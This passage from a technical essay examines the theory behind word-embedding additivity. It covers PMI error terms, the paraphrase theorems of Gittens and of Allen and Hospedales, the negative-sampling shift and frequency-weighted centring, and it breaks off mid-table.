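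The surplus causes a large error when word frequencies are realistic. Suppose "the" makes up 80% of all context words and the other four make up 5% each. Suppose also that "the" is exactly as frequent near "royal" and near "man" as it is elsewhere, and that the other ratios are unchanged.

| Context word | Overall | Near "royal" | Near "man" | Given both | From the sum of softmax vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
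| the | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| duke | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 0.9% |
| tiara | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 0.3% |
| beard | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.75% | 0.3% |
| saucepan | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.1% |

"Duke" occurs more often than usual near both words, but their sum gives it less than a fifth of its ordinary frequency. The sum's divergence from the correct distribution is 0.35, compared with 0.11 for "queen". By this measure, the vector for "queen" expresses "royal and man" better than the sum does.

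In real text the frequencies are even more uneven. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) gives the frequency of "the" as about 5.9% and that of "isotropy" as about 3.5 per 100 million words, a ratio of 1.7 million. Adding two softmax vectors therefore exaggerates the probability of "the" relative to "isotropy" by this ratio, and adding three exaggerates it by the square of the ratio.

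Gittens and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, but defend it by citing a finding by Mikolov and colleagues that additivity works better when word frequencies are closer to uniform. Deleting frequent words before training, as word2vec does, raised accuracy on phrase analogies from 19% to 47% for hierarchical softmax and from 27% to 42% for negative sampling with k = 15. On word analogies, hierarchical softmax rose from 47% to 55%, while negative sampling stayed at 61%.

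This is weak support, for two reasons. First, the deletion leaves frequencies far from uniform. At the usual threshold, "the" would still be about 22,000 times as frequent as "isotropy". Second, and more importantly, these scores come from analogies, which involve a subtraction. In king − man + woman, "king" and "woman" each contribute a copy of p(c), and subtracting "man" removes one, leaving one, which is the right number. The improvement must therefore have another cause.

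### How PMI removes the surplus

PMI solves the problem by dividing each word's distribution by p(c) before anyone adds anything. If we divide both sides of the formula for the set by p(c), the powers of p(c) distribute evenly:

p(c | w₁, …, w_m) / p(c) ∝ [ p(c | w₁) / p(c) ] × … × [ p(c | w_m) / p(c) ]

The logarithm of each bracket is a PMI value. The PMI vector of the set is therefore the sum of the words' PMI vectors, plus a constant that is the same for every context word. The constant is zero if the words are independent overall. This step does not require equal frequencies. In the earlier example, "the" has a PMI of 0 with both words, so its entry in the sum is also 0, and "duke" still has a combined ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the ratios by the overall frequencies gives the correct 80% and 11.25%.

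We can also repair the theorem itself. Yokoi and colleagues classify embedding models by the factor that stands in front of the exponential. In a softmax model the factor is the same for every word. In the model that they associate with SGNS, it is the word's frequency:

p(c | w) = p(c) exp(v_w · u_c) / Z_w

where Z_w makes the probabilities add up to one. If we put this into the formula for the set, the m copies of p(c) meet the factor p(c)^(1−m), and one copy is left:

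p(c | w₁, …, w_m) ∝ p(c) exp((v_w₁ + … + v_w_m) · u_c)

The distribution of context words given the set has the same form as the distribution for a single word whose vector is the sum of the set's vectors. The sum therefore has zero divergence from the set, whatever the word frequencies. The words don't have to be independent overall, only given each context word, because the rescaling absorbs any constant factor.

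Standard SGNS is close to this model but does not match it exactly. In the formulation of *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the factor in front is the noise distribution, which is proportional to p(c)^0.75. Adding two vectors then leaves an extra factor of p(c)^0.25. This factor is 36 times larger for "the" than for "isotropy", which is far less than 1.7 million but still noticeable.

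### Other objections to the theorem

The most quoted objection to Gittens and colleagues' theorem is that it assumes uniform word frequencies. Allen and Hospedales add that the theorem describes the softmax, not negative sampling, which Gittens and colleagues treat as a fast approximation to the softmax. The two objections are connected, because the theorem needs uniform frequencies only for a model that does not divide by frequency, and SGNS largely does. Correcting the mistake about negative sampling therefore strengthens the case for additivity.

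Independence given the context word is harder to defend. Skip-gram assumes that the words in a window are independent once the central word is known, and Gittens and colleagues derive their formula for sets from this assumption. Real text does not obey it. Whatever the central word is, a window that contains "Hong" very probably contains "Kong". Allen and Hospedales say the assumption sets all joint probabilities beyond pairs to zero, but the proof actually sets them equal to products. In a later thesis, Allen restates the objection as one about conditional independence. The objection also applies to the short derivation from PMI, which makes the same assumption.

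Allen also objects to the definition of a paraphrase, because some word always has the smallest divergence, even when every word in the vocabulary is a poor match. If we removed "king" from the small example, "royal" would beat "queen" and become the paraphrase of "royal" and "man". Allen and Hospedales instead require the two distributions to be close for every context word.

Gittens and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. The theorem identifies an ideal vector, but probably no word in the vocabulary has exactly that vector. They suggest taking the word at the smallest angle to it, and justify this with a bound. If two word vectors are scaled to length 1 and their cosine is s, their inner products with a context vector u_c differ by at most √(2(1 − s)) times the length of u_c. At a cosine of 0.9, that is 0.45 times the length, while the inner product itself is at most the length. The bound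 shows that words at a very small angle have similar favourite contexts, but it is too loose to show much at the moderate cosines where researchers usually find the nearest word.

The theorem is still very useful. Earlier explanations relied on multiplying the two context distributions, but Gittens and colleagues derived the correct combination, which differs from the product by a known power of word frequency. Their formula for sets does not involve embeddings, so it holds for any words that are independent given their contexts and requires no assumption about how word vectors are arranged in space. For a true softmax model, the rule of matching average context vectors also holds at any word frequencies, although using it requires solving equations, whereas SGNS users just add vectors.

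## The exact identity and its error terms

The short derivation from PMI needs two independence assumptions and a word that is exactly the conjunction of the words added. Few real words meet these conditions, so Allen and Hospedales start with arbitrary words and calculate how far the sum of their PMI vectors is from the PMI vector of the single word meant to match it. The result is an exact equation with three error terms, which are all zero when the conditions hold.

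### From assumptions to error terms

Let W be the set of words whose vectors we add, such as "royal" and "man", and let w* be the word that we compare with the sum. For w* to paraphrase W, its induced distribution must be close to that of the set, p(c | W), for every context word. The paraphrase error measures the mismatch:

ρ_c = log [ p(c | w*) / p(c | W) ]

Two further terms measure how far the words in W depend on each other:

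σ_c = log [ p(W | c) / (p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c)) ]

τ = log [ p(W) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)) ]

For larger sets, the denominators have one factor per word. The paraphrase error ρ_c is zero if c is as likely to appear near w* as near all the words in W together. σ_c is zero if those words occur independently in the windows around c, and τ is zero if they occur independently in the corpus as a whole. ρ and σ have an entry for every context word, and τ is a single number. The difference σ_c − τ is the dependence error.

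To prove the equation, we split the PMI of w* into two parts:

PMI(w*, c) = log [ p(c | w*) / p(c | W) ] + log [ p(c | W) / p(c) ]

The first logarithm is ρ_c. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the second equals p(W | c) / p(W). The definitions of σ and τ let us write p(W | c) as e^(σ_c) p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c), and p(W) as e^τ p(w₁) p(w₂). Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the PMI values of w₁ and w₂, plus σ_c − τ. So

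PMI(w*, c) = PMI(w₁, c) + PMI(w₂, c) + ρ_c + σ_c − τ

This is Lemma 1 of Allen and Hospedales.

### An equation that holds for any words

The proof doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the equation also holds if we replace "king" with "queen". In the small example with four context words, "queen" reverses the preferences of "man", so "duke" is a third as frequent near "queen" as it is near "royal" and "man" together. The paraphrase error for "duke" is therefore log (1/3), or −1.10. Adding this to the sum's prediction of 0.81 gives −0.29, the correct PMI of "queen" with "duke". "Queen" is still a bad paraphrase, because the error is either 1.10 or −1.10 for every context word.

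Allen stresses in the later thesis that the lemma is an identity, true of all words. The lemma alone therefore explains nothing about "king". The explanation comes from the further claim that the errors are small for words that people would accept as paraphrases.

The total error does not depend on how often the words in W occur together. The probability p(c | W) is in the denominator of ρ_c and the numerator of σ_c − τ, so it cancels. The total is therefore the PMI of w* with c minus the sum of the PMIs of the words in W with c, which we can calculate from ordinary pair counts. The joint occurrences only determine how this total divides into paraphrase error and dependence error.

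### Royal and man as dependent words

Suppose "royal" and "man" occur together twice as often as independence predicts near every context word. Then σ is log 2, or 0.693, in all four entries. The words also occur together twice as often overall, so τ is log 2 as well. The two terms cancel, so the sum is exact even though the words are not independent.

Now suppose that the doubling happens only near "duke". The entries of σ are then 0.693 for "duke" and 0 for the others. To find τ, we average the products of the ratios over the four equally common context words, doubling the one for "duke":

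(2 × 2.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 1.5625

This gives τ = log 1.5625, or 0.446. The induced distribution of the pair is now 72% "duke", 12% each for "tiara" and "beard", and 4% "saucepan", compared with 56%, 19%, 19% and 6% before. A perfect paraphrase, with ρ = 0 throughout, has these PMI values:

| Context word | Sum of PMI values | σ − τ | PMI of perfect paraphrase | Ratio from the sum | True ratio |
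|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| duke | 0.811 | 0.247 | 1.058 | 2.25 | 2.88 |
| tiara | −0.288 | −0.446 | −0.734 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| beard | −0.288 | −0.446 | −0.734 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| saucepan | −1.386 | −0.446 | −1.833 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The sum is too low by 0.247 for "duke" and too high by 0.446 for each of the other three words. Those three have the larger errors even though all the extra co-occurrences happen near "duke", because the probabilities must add up to one and a larger share for "duke" leaves less for the rest.

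Theorem 1 of Allen and Hospedales carries the equation over to embeddings. If a linear map L turns PMI vectors into embeddings, we can apply it to both sides:

v_w* = v_w₁ + v_w₂ + L(ρ + σ − τ)

where τ comes off every entry. A least-squares fit to the PMI table gives such a map. Whether SGNS comes close enough to one is a separate question.

In the two-dimensional version of the example, the sum is (1, 1). With the same context vectors, the least-squares fit gives the perfect paraphrase the vector (1.39, 1.39). The two point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and the error doesn't affect cosine similarity. If the doubling happened only near "tiara", the vector would be (1.31, 0.68) and the cosine would be 0.95. The effect of a given amount of dependence on cosine similarity therefore varies with the context words it occurs near.

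### Whether the dependence terms cancel only by chance

Allen and Hospedales remark that σ and τ "bear no obvious relationship to one another" and can cancel only by chance, which is improbable when there are many dimensions. But there is a relationship. The calculation of τ for the "duke" example works for any two words:

e^τ = Σ p(c) × e^(σ_c) × [ p(w₁ | c) / p(w₁) ] × [ p(w₂ | c) / p(w₂) ]

If the words become twice as likely to occur together near every context word, each e^(σ_c) doubles and so does e^τ, so the difference σ_c − τ stays the same. A general tendency of two words to occur together therefore necessarily cancels, but the variation in σ from one context word to the next does not. The remark is right about exact cancellation, which would require σ_c to equal τ for every word in the vocabulary. Approximate cancellation only requires σ to be roughly constant and the product of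 the two words' ratios to average about 1.

If that average is not 1, a constant error remains. "Regal" had the same ratios as "royal", so their products averaged 1.25. If the two words are independent near each context word, σ is 0 and τ is log 1.25, or 0.22. If they occur together near every context word twice as often as they would if independent, σ is log 2, or 0.69, and τ is log 2.5, or 0.92. In both cases, the sum is 0.22 too high for every context word.

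*What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2018) describes this geometrically. For any word w, the probabilities p(c | w) add up to 1, so the ratios p(c | w) / p(c) average 1 when weighted by p(c). This confines PMI vectors to a curved surface. No PMI vector can have only positive entries, for example, because a word cannot make every context word more likely. The sum of two PMI vectors usually lies off the surface, as it does for "royal" and "regal", so no word could have that sum as its PMI vector. The dependence error goes from the sum to a point on the surface, and the paraphrase error goes from that point along the surface to w*.

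The picture does not fit every case. When "royal" and "man" are dependent only near "duke", their sum still lies on the surface because its ratios average 1, so it is the PMI vector of a possible word, but not of the pair. Allen and colleagues allow for such cases and call them a "meaningless coincidence".

The averages also partly explain an observation in Allen's thesis, that the net dependence error tends to be negative, which means that sums overstate the PMI values of the combination. Combined words often share contexts, so the products of their ratios tend to average more than 1, as those of "royal" and "regal" do. The true ratios for the pair must average exactly 1, so the correction must be downward on balance.

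### Joint probabilities in a finite corpus

Allen and Hospedales assume that no probability is zero. Because the error terms contain logarithms of joint probabilities, this assumption must also cover p(W) for every set of words W much smaller than the context window.

The meaning of p(W) is not obvious, because a window has only one target word, so "royal" and "man" cannot both be at its centre. Allen and Hospedales solve this by swapping the roles, putting c at the centre and asking whether the window around it contains all the words in W. Then p(W | c) is the share of windows centred on c that contain both words, and p(c | W) is the share of windows containing both words that are centred on c. PMI is computed from positions in windows rather than whole windows, but the difference adds about the same constant to σ and τ, so it cancels.

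Such windows are rare, which makes p(c | W) hard to estimate. Text8, a common test corpus, contains about 17 million words of Wikipedia. Suppose that "royal" makes up one word in 10,000 and "man" one in 1,000, and that windows reach five words to each side. By chance, about 150 windows would then contain both words. "Royal" alone yields about 17,000 target–context pairs, enough for a rough PMI vector. But the 150 windows have at most 150 different centre words, so at most 150 words in the vocabulary have a non-zero estimate of p(c | W). For all the others, the paraphrase error involves the logarithm of zero.

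Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tried to measure the error terms in text8. They took their word pairs from a standard set of analogy questions, and only 16% of the pairs ever occurred together in a window of length five. For those that did, they counted how often each of 71,290 words appeared at the centre of such a window. Where a logarithm was infinite, they replaced it with plus or minus the logarithm of 10¹⁵, which is 34.5, and where the ratio was zero to zero, they set the logarithm to 0. An entry of 34.5 is about fifty times the value of σ for "duke" in the example, so a single missing count can outweigh much real dependence.

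Small counts are hardly better than zeros for estimating σ_c. If independence predicts 0.1 occurrences of a triple, the triple either never occurs, which makes the estimate minus infinity, or occurs at least ten times as often as predicted, which makes it at least 2.3. PMI already tends to exaggerate the association between rare pairs of words, as *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) points out, and triples are even rarer.

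Allen and Hospedales reply that zeros become less common as the corpus or the window grows, and that a window can be very large if distant words count for less. A larger corpus helps, but a larger window changes what we are measuring, because long windows mainly capture similarity of topic while short ones mainly capture similarity of kind. A word could paraphrase "royal" and "man" in windows of fifty words but not in windows of five.

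We can also read p(W) as the true probability in an unlimited supply of similar text. It is then positive for any words that could occur together, but we can't measure it directly from a corpus. Fournier and Dunbar's word2vec vectors reached normal scores on the analogy questions, although most of the relevant words never shared a window in the training text. The same could happen with sums, because SGNS learns only from pairs. If two words never share a window, the gap between the sum of their vectors and a third word's vector is still defined, but corpus counts can't divide it into paraphrase error and dependence error. The drawback of using the true probability instead is that explaining such a sum by paraphrase then relies on the contexts the two words would have if they did occur together.

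One way to handle the sparse counts is to pool them. Frandsen and Ge (2019), in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, define a PMI for three words and approximate the table of these values using the word vectors and one shared d × d × d array, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the array has a million entries. It supplies a correction to add to the sum of two word vectors, such as those of an adjective and its noun. Because all pairs share the array, frequent phrases help estimate the correction for rare ones.

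### Why a small gap does not prove a paraphrase

If w* paraphrases W and the net dependence error is small, the vector of w* lies near the sum. But a word's vector can also lie near the sum without the word paraphrasing W. In the example where "royal" and "man" are dependent near "duke", suppose the vocabulary also contains "monarch", whose context words are 56% "duke", 19% "tiara", 19% "beard" and 6% "saucepan". Its PMI vector is exactly the sum. The pair's distribution over the same words is 72%, 12%, 12% and 4%, so "monarch" has a paraphrase error of −0.247 for "duke" and 0.446 for each of the others. These are the dependence errors with their signs reversed. "Monarch" is closer to the sum than a perfect paraphrase would be, although its KL divergence from the pair is 0.05 and that of a perfect paraphrase is 0.

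Allen and Hospedales acknowledge such false positives but consider them highly unlikely, since the errors would have to cancel across the whole vocabulary. That is a fair judgement about a word picked at random, but researchers test sums by searching the vocabulary for the nearest word, the one with the smallest total error. The search is therefore more likely to return a word whose paraphrase error offsets part of the dependence error. Compression to a few hundred dimensions can also produce false positives, by hiding errors that are large in the full PMI vectors.

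Allen and Hospedales also check whether a weaker notion of paraphrase would be enough. Suppose that w* is merely the word with the smallest KL divergence from the set, as in the definition by Gittens and colleagues. Averaging the identity over the contexts of W gives

v_w* · û = (v_w₁ + v_w₂) · û − D + σ̂ − τ

where D is the divergence, and û and σ̂ are the averages of u_c and σ_c, weighted by p(c | W). This is a single equation, so it cannot determine a vector with hundreds of entries. In the two-dimensional example with independent words, "royal" has a divergence of 0.13 from the pair. The equation then requires only that the two coordinates of its vector add up to 1. The actual vector, (1, 0), satisfies this, but so does (5, −4), which is nowhere near the sum.

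This is why Allen and Hospedales require the distributions to match for every context word. The drawback of their stricter definition is that rare context words count as much as common ones, because the entries of ρ are, as Allen and colleagues observe, the components of a KL divergence without their weights. If a context word makes up one in a million words near the set and one in 100 million near w*, it adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, but its entry in ρ is −4.6. Almost any real word will have some entries of this size, and the definition sets no threshold for how small the errors must be.

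### What the theory removes and what it leaves to measurement

Allen and Hospedales need neither the equal word frequencies nor the softmax model that Gittens and colleagues' theorem assumes. They don't need to assume independence either, because their equation includes terms that measure any departure from it. They also make no assumption about how word vectors are distributed. They do assume that inner products equal PMI, and Naito and colleagues object that this ignores terms in SGNS and GloVe that are not negligible.

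The theory does not predict how large the errors are for particular words. It shows that "royal" + "man" will land near "king" if "king" has the right contexts and the dependence is fairly even, but whether English text meets these conditions has to be measured. The theory also suggests where sums should fail. "Hot" and "dog" occur together near "mustard" far more often than independence predicts, but probably not near "kennel". The entries of σ then differ widely, and a single τ cannot offset them all. The sum should therefore understate the link with "mustard" and overstate the link with "kennel".

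## The shift, word frequency and centring

The derivations so far assume that the inner product v_w · u_c equals PMI, which is not quite true of trained vectors. In SGNS, the product differs from PMI by the shift and a term for the noise distribution. In GloVe, it differs by whatever part of the word frequencies the biases fail to absorb. This difference matters little when we compare two single words, because both contain it once, but a sum contains it once for every word added.

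### What the shift does to a sum

Suppose that SGNS draws its random words in proportion to their frequency, and that the PMI vector of "king" is exactly the sum of those of "royal" and "man". Then

v_king · u_c = PMI(king, c) − log k

(v_royal + v_man) · u_c = PMI(king, c) − 2 log k

For two words, the sum is too low by log k for every context word. For m words, it is too low by (m − 1) log k, as Allen and Hospedales note in a corollary to their theorem. With k = 15, the error is 2.71 for two words and 5.42 for three. In the example with four context words, the PMI values of "king" run from −1.39 to 0.81, so an error of 2.71 is larger than their whole range. The usual noise exponent of 0.75 adds a further error, log [p(c)/q(c)], which varies with the context word.

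Allen and colleagues point out that training can avoid the shift by dividing the loss from each set of k random pairs by k. This gives the same optimum as k = 1 but keeps all k draws. Setting k to 1 instead gives poorer vectors. Standard word2vec uses k > 1 without the division, so it keeps the shift.

The shift should also be visible in the geometry. All inner products can fall by the same amount if the target vectors share a component that points away from every context vector. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson found something close to this in 50-dimensional vectors trained on text8. All 400 words they sampled from four frequency bands had a large positive inner product with the average word vector. The context vectors pointed the opposite way, and nearly all inner products between target and context vectors were negative. When they raised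 the number of random pairs from 1 to 15, the word vectors aligned more strongly with their average. GloVe vectors did not show this pattern. Mimno and Thompson attribute the effect to early training, when all inner products are near zero and the k random pairs outweigh the single real one. The formula for the optimum implies that part of the separation should remain when training ends.

For GloVe, rearranging the optimum gives

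PMI(w, c) = v_w · u_c + (a_w − log p(w)) + (b_c − log p(c)) − log Z

The extra terms would cancel if every bias equalled log (n/√Z), but trained biases only approximate this value, some more closely than others. The sum of the vectors for "royal" and "man" therefore contains the deviations of those two words, while the vector for "king" contains its own deviation.

To see how large these errors are, Naito and colleagues trained 300-dimensional SGNS and GloVe vectors on text8, with k = 15 for SGNS, and plotted PMI(w, c) − v_w · u_c for pairs of words that occur together more than once. The errors were not negligible for either method. The plot leaves out the many pairs that never occur together.

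### Subtracting the average word

Naito and colleagues remove most of the error after training, by frequency-weighted centring. They compute the average target vector and the average context vector, weighting each word by its frequency, and subtract them:

v̄ = Σ p(w) v_w  and  ū = Σ p(c) u_c

To prove that this works, we write the optima of SGNS and GloVe in a common form:

PMI(w, c) = v_w · u_c + α_w + β_c + γ

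| Method | α_w (target word) | β_c (context word) | γ (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0 | log [q(c)/p(c)] | log k |
| GloVe | a_w − log p(w) | b_c − log p(c) | −log Z |

Multiplying out the inner product of two centred vectors gives

(v_w − v̄) · (u_c − ū) = v_w · u_c − v̄ · u_c − v_w · ū + v̄ · ū

In the table of inner products, with a row for each target word and a column for each context word, this means subtracting the row and column averages from each cell and adding back the average of the whole table. Any term that is constant along each row or down each column cancels, so α_w, β_c and γ disappear whatever their values, leaving the PMI table centred in the same way.

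The averages of the PMI table are KL divergences. For the row of w,

Σ p(c) PMI(w, c) = Σ p(c) log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ] = −D(p ‖ p(· | w))

where p on its own stands for the overall distribution of words. If we write ε_w for this divergence, ε_c for the matching one of a context word, and ε̄ for the frequency-weighted average of ε_w, we get

PMI(w, c) = (v_w − v̄) · (u_c − ū) − ε_w − ε_c + ε̄

This is Theorem 1 of Naito and colleagues. It holds for SGNS and GloVe alike, and it contains no shift, noise distribution or bias.

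The remaining terms are small when PMI is small. The ratio p(c | w)/p(c) is e to the power of the PMI, which for small values is about 1 + PMI + PMI²/2. The average of these ratios, weighted by p(c), is exactly 1, so the average PMI is about minus half the average of PMI². This makes ε_w second order in PMI. In the example, "royal" has PMI values of 0.41 and −0.69 and an ε of 0.14. If its ratios were 1.05 and 0.95 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, its PMI values would shrink to about a tenth and its ε to about a hundredth, 0.001.

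Real PMI values are often large, however. Church and Hanks measured 7.4 for "doctors" and "nurses". If some context word c never occurs near w, p(c | w) is zero and ε_w is infinite. Like Allen and Hospedales's identity, the theorem therefore requires that no probability is zero. Even then, it guarantees small errors only for words whose contexts differ little from ordinary text.

Since ε_w is minus an average of PMI values, it is additive whenever PMI is. In the example, ε is 0.144 for each of "royal" and "man" and 0.288 for "king", so these terms cancel when we compare "king" with the sum of "royal" and "man". The remaining gap for each context word is ε̄ − ε_c, which averages zero over the text, whereas the shift lowers every entry by 2.71.

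Centring helps because adding two word vectors counts the shift and the noise term once too often. A word scattered at random through the corpus has zero PMI with every word, so its SGNS vector, v₀, contains only those two terms. The correct sum for "royal" and "man" is therefore v_royal + v_man − v₀. Measuring all vectors from v₀ instead of from the origin makes this correction automatically.

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, created such a word by inserting a made-up token at random points in 482 million words of Wikipedia, as one word in 200. They then trained vectors with CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its surroundings. The token's vector had a length of about 2.5, not zero, and they asked whether moving the origin there would improve results on similarity tests. The frequency-weighted average v̄ estimates this point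 without altering the corpus. Very common function words give another estimate, since their contexts are close to those of text in general. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, tried both estimates in a formula that should give a line of slope 1. The average of "the", "of" and "and" gave a slope of 0.909, and v̄ gave 1.384, so v̄ appears to be the rougher estimate.

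### Uniform averages and All-but-the-Top

An older method subtracts the plain average vector, in which every word counts equally. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that this vector is far from zero. Across five sets of word vectors, its length was roughly a sixth to a half of the average word vector's length. For skip-gram, the two lengths were 1.25 and 2.32. They subtract the average vector and delete the few directions in which the word vectors vary most, about one for every hundred dimensions. The top two of these directions largely reflect word frequency. They justify this by assuming isotropy, meaning that word vectors spread evenly over all directions. Naito and colleagues object that nobody has shown why isotropy should make vectors perform better.

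In the proof above, any weights that add up to one remove α_w, β_c and γ, so uniform centring also removes the shift. But uniform centring introduces unweighted averages of PMI, which are not of second order, because the ratios average 1 only when we weight them by frequency. Suppose a language has two context words. One makes up 90% of the text and is 0.9 times as frequent near w as in the text overall, while the other makes up 10% and is 1.9 times as frequent. The weighted average of the PMI values is −0.03, and the unweighted average is 0.27.

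In a real vocabulary, the unweighted average mostly reflects rare words. Yokoi and colleagues illustrate this with 50 words drawn at random from a vocabulary and 50 from running text. The vocabulary sample included "skookum", "hexahedron" and many surnames, while the text sample included "the", "of", "station" and "white".

On a standard test of sentence similarity, uniform centring lowered the score of GloVe vectors from 46.2 to 45.2, and frequency-weighted centring raised it to 52.3. Word2vec vectors scored 55.9 with uniform centring and 58.8 with frequency-weighted centring. Also equalising the spread of the vectors in all directions, again with frequency weights, brought both GloVe and word2vec to about 67.

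### Tests on sentences, phrases and words

Naito and colleagues ran three tests of addition, using 300-dimensional vectors trained on 2.1 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 15. For sentences, they added the word vectors in each sentence, took the cosine between the sums for each pair of sentences, and correlated the cosines with human ratings of the pairs' similarity. The table averages these correlations over five yearly test sets. For word sums, it gives the mean reciprocal rank, explained below.

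| Test | Original | Uniform centring | All-but-the-Top | Frequency-weighted centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, SGNS | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Sentences, GloVe | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Word sums, SGNS | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Word sums, GloVe | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.078 |

Frequency weights clearly perform better on sentences, but this test compares sums only with other sums, not with the vector of anything that has the combined meaning. Centring could also help simply because words such as "the" lie close to the weighted average, so subtracting it leaves them with short vectors and little influence on the sum. Ignoring function words helps when comparing sentences, whether or not addition expresses "and".

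The phrase test is more direct. Naito and colleagues merged phrases such as "card game" into single units before training, keeping only phrases whose meaning people had judged to follow from their parts. They then ranked all vocabulary entries by closeness to the sum of the two word vectors and recorded where the phrase's own vector fell. Frequency-weighted centring increased the number of phrases in the top ten by a factor of 1.7 for SGNS, and the number in the top hundred by a factor of 3.5 for GloVe.

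The test of word sums used triples built from an analogy test set, such as "Thailand" + "capital" = "Bangkok", covering ten relations. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the expected word. It is 1 if the expected word always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second. Centring raised the score from 0.028 to 0.071 for SGNS and from 0.067 to 0.078 for GloVe.

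These are large relative gains, but the scores are very low. An expected word that ranks first scores 1, so a mean of 0.071 implies that at most 7.1% ranked first. If all the expected words had the same rank, it would be about 14th. The two added words may partly explain the low scores, because the ranking seems to cover the whole vocabulary and a sum usually lies close to the words that went into it. If the added words always took the first two places, the highest possible score would be 0.33. Even then, at most 21% of the expected words could have ranked third. Some triples also fit the idea of a conjunction loosely, since Naito and colleagues took the second word from the name of the relation, such as "sound" for animals and their noises.

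Uniform centring and All-but-the-Top did slightly better than frequency weights on the SGNS word sums. This fits the proof, since all three remove the shift. The word sums are therefore evidence that the shift makes results worse, but among the SGNS results, only the sentence scores were clearly better with frequency weights.

### "Or" as an average

The same equations cover a word that can stand for either of two others. "Case", for example, can mean a box or an instance. If w occurs wherever w₁ or w₂ would, its probabilities are sums:

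p(w | c) = p(w₁ | c) + p(w₂ | c)  and  p(w) = p(w₁) + p(w₂)

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

PMI(w, c) = log [ s₁ exp(PMI(w₁, c)) + s₂ exp(PMI(w₂, c)) ]

where s₁ = p(w₁)/p(w) and s₂ = p(w₂)/p(w) are the shares of the two words, which add up to one. If the PMI values are small, exp(x) is about 1 + x and log(1 + x) is about x, so

PMI(w, c) ≈ s₁ PMI(w₁, c) + s₂ PMI(w₂, c)

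and the vector of w is approximately s₁ v_w₁ + s₂ v_w₂. "Or" is an average weighted by frequency. The average contains the shift exactly once, as any single word vector does, so this formula needs no centring.

The approximation never overestimates the PMI, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If "royal" and "man" are equally frequent, and "tiara" has a ratio of 1.5 with one and 0.5 with the other, then its ratio with "royal or man" is 1. The PMI is therefore 0, but the average of the two separate PMI values is −0.14.

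To test the formula, Naito and colleagues made 500 artificial "or" words. They picked random pairs such as "apple" and "banana", replaced both words in each pair with a single new token in a copy of the corpus, and trained on the original and the copy together. The new token's vector had an average cosine of 0.936 with the predicted average for SGNS and 0.907 for GloVe. With the two original words left out, the new token was almost always the nearest to this average among about 2 million entries, with average ranks of 1.012 for SGNS and 1.000 for GloVe.

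Real words fit much less well than the artificial ones. For 985 nouns from WordNet, a database that links general words to more specific ones, the SGNS cosine between the general word and the predicted average was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for a randomly chosen word. For "computer" or "phone", the intended answer "electronics" ranked seventh, after words such as "computers", "software" and "internet". Real general words do not occur wherever their specific cases do, whereas the artificial ones were constructed to do so.

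*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula for words with several senses. "Tie" can refer to a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. If every occurrence were labelled with its sense and each sense had its own trained vector, the vector of "tie" should be the average of the sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. This is because, in the paper's model of text, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it, so averaging the contexts of two senses averages their vectors with the same weights. This argument does not need PMI to be small, but it relies on assumptions about how text arises that Naito and colleagues do not make.

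Arora and colleagues also merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. With 1,000 merged pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted vectors. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the best weighted combination of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram. A random direction in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the best combination of three vectors. Because this test allows any weights, it supports the claim that the senses add, but not the claim that their frequencies set the weights.

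### "Not" within a category

Opposites tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Naito and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.5 between "love" and "hate". They therefore define "not" only within a category, a set of words that contains both opposites. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among words for parents, but "daughter" among words for the relation of parent and child.

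Within the category, "not w" means any member of A other than w, so the "or" formula gives its vector as the weighted average of the others. If v_A is the weighted average of the whole category and s is the share of w in it, then

v_not-w − v_A ≈ −[ s / (1 − s) ] (v_w − v_A)

"Not w" lies on the opposite side of the category's centre from w. If the category has only two words and they are equally frequent, "not w" is the mirror image of w.

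The evidence is a plot of GloVe vectors for the numbers from −9 to 9. In it, 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the centre of the positive numbers, and the positive and negative numbers lie on opposite sides of the centre of all the numbers. This is weak support, because in any set of points, each point lies opposite the average of the others when measured from the overall average. The interesting claim is that a word's usual opposite lies near the average of the others, and the plot does not test this for words other than numbers.

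### When "and" and "or" point the same way

If two words are equally frequent, their "or" vector is half their sum, and their "and" vector, once the shift is removed, is the full sum. Both vectors point in the same direction, and cosine ignores length, so a search for the nearest word by cosine gives the same result for both. Adding "computer" and "phone" might give "smartphone", which is both, or "electronics", which covers either.

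The exact PMI vectors differ slightly in direction, because the "or" formula is an approximation:

| Context word | "royal and man" | "royal or man" |
|---|---|---|
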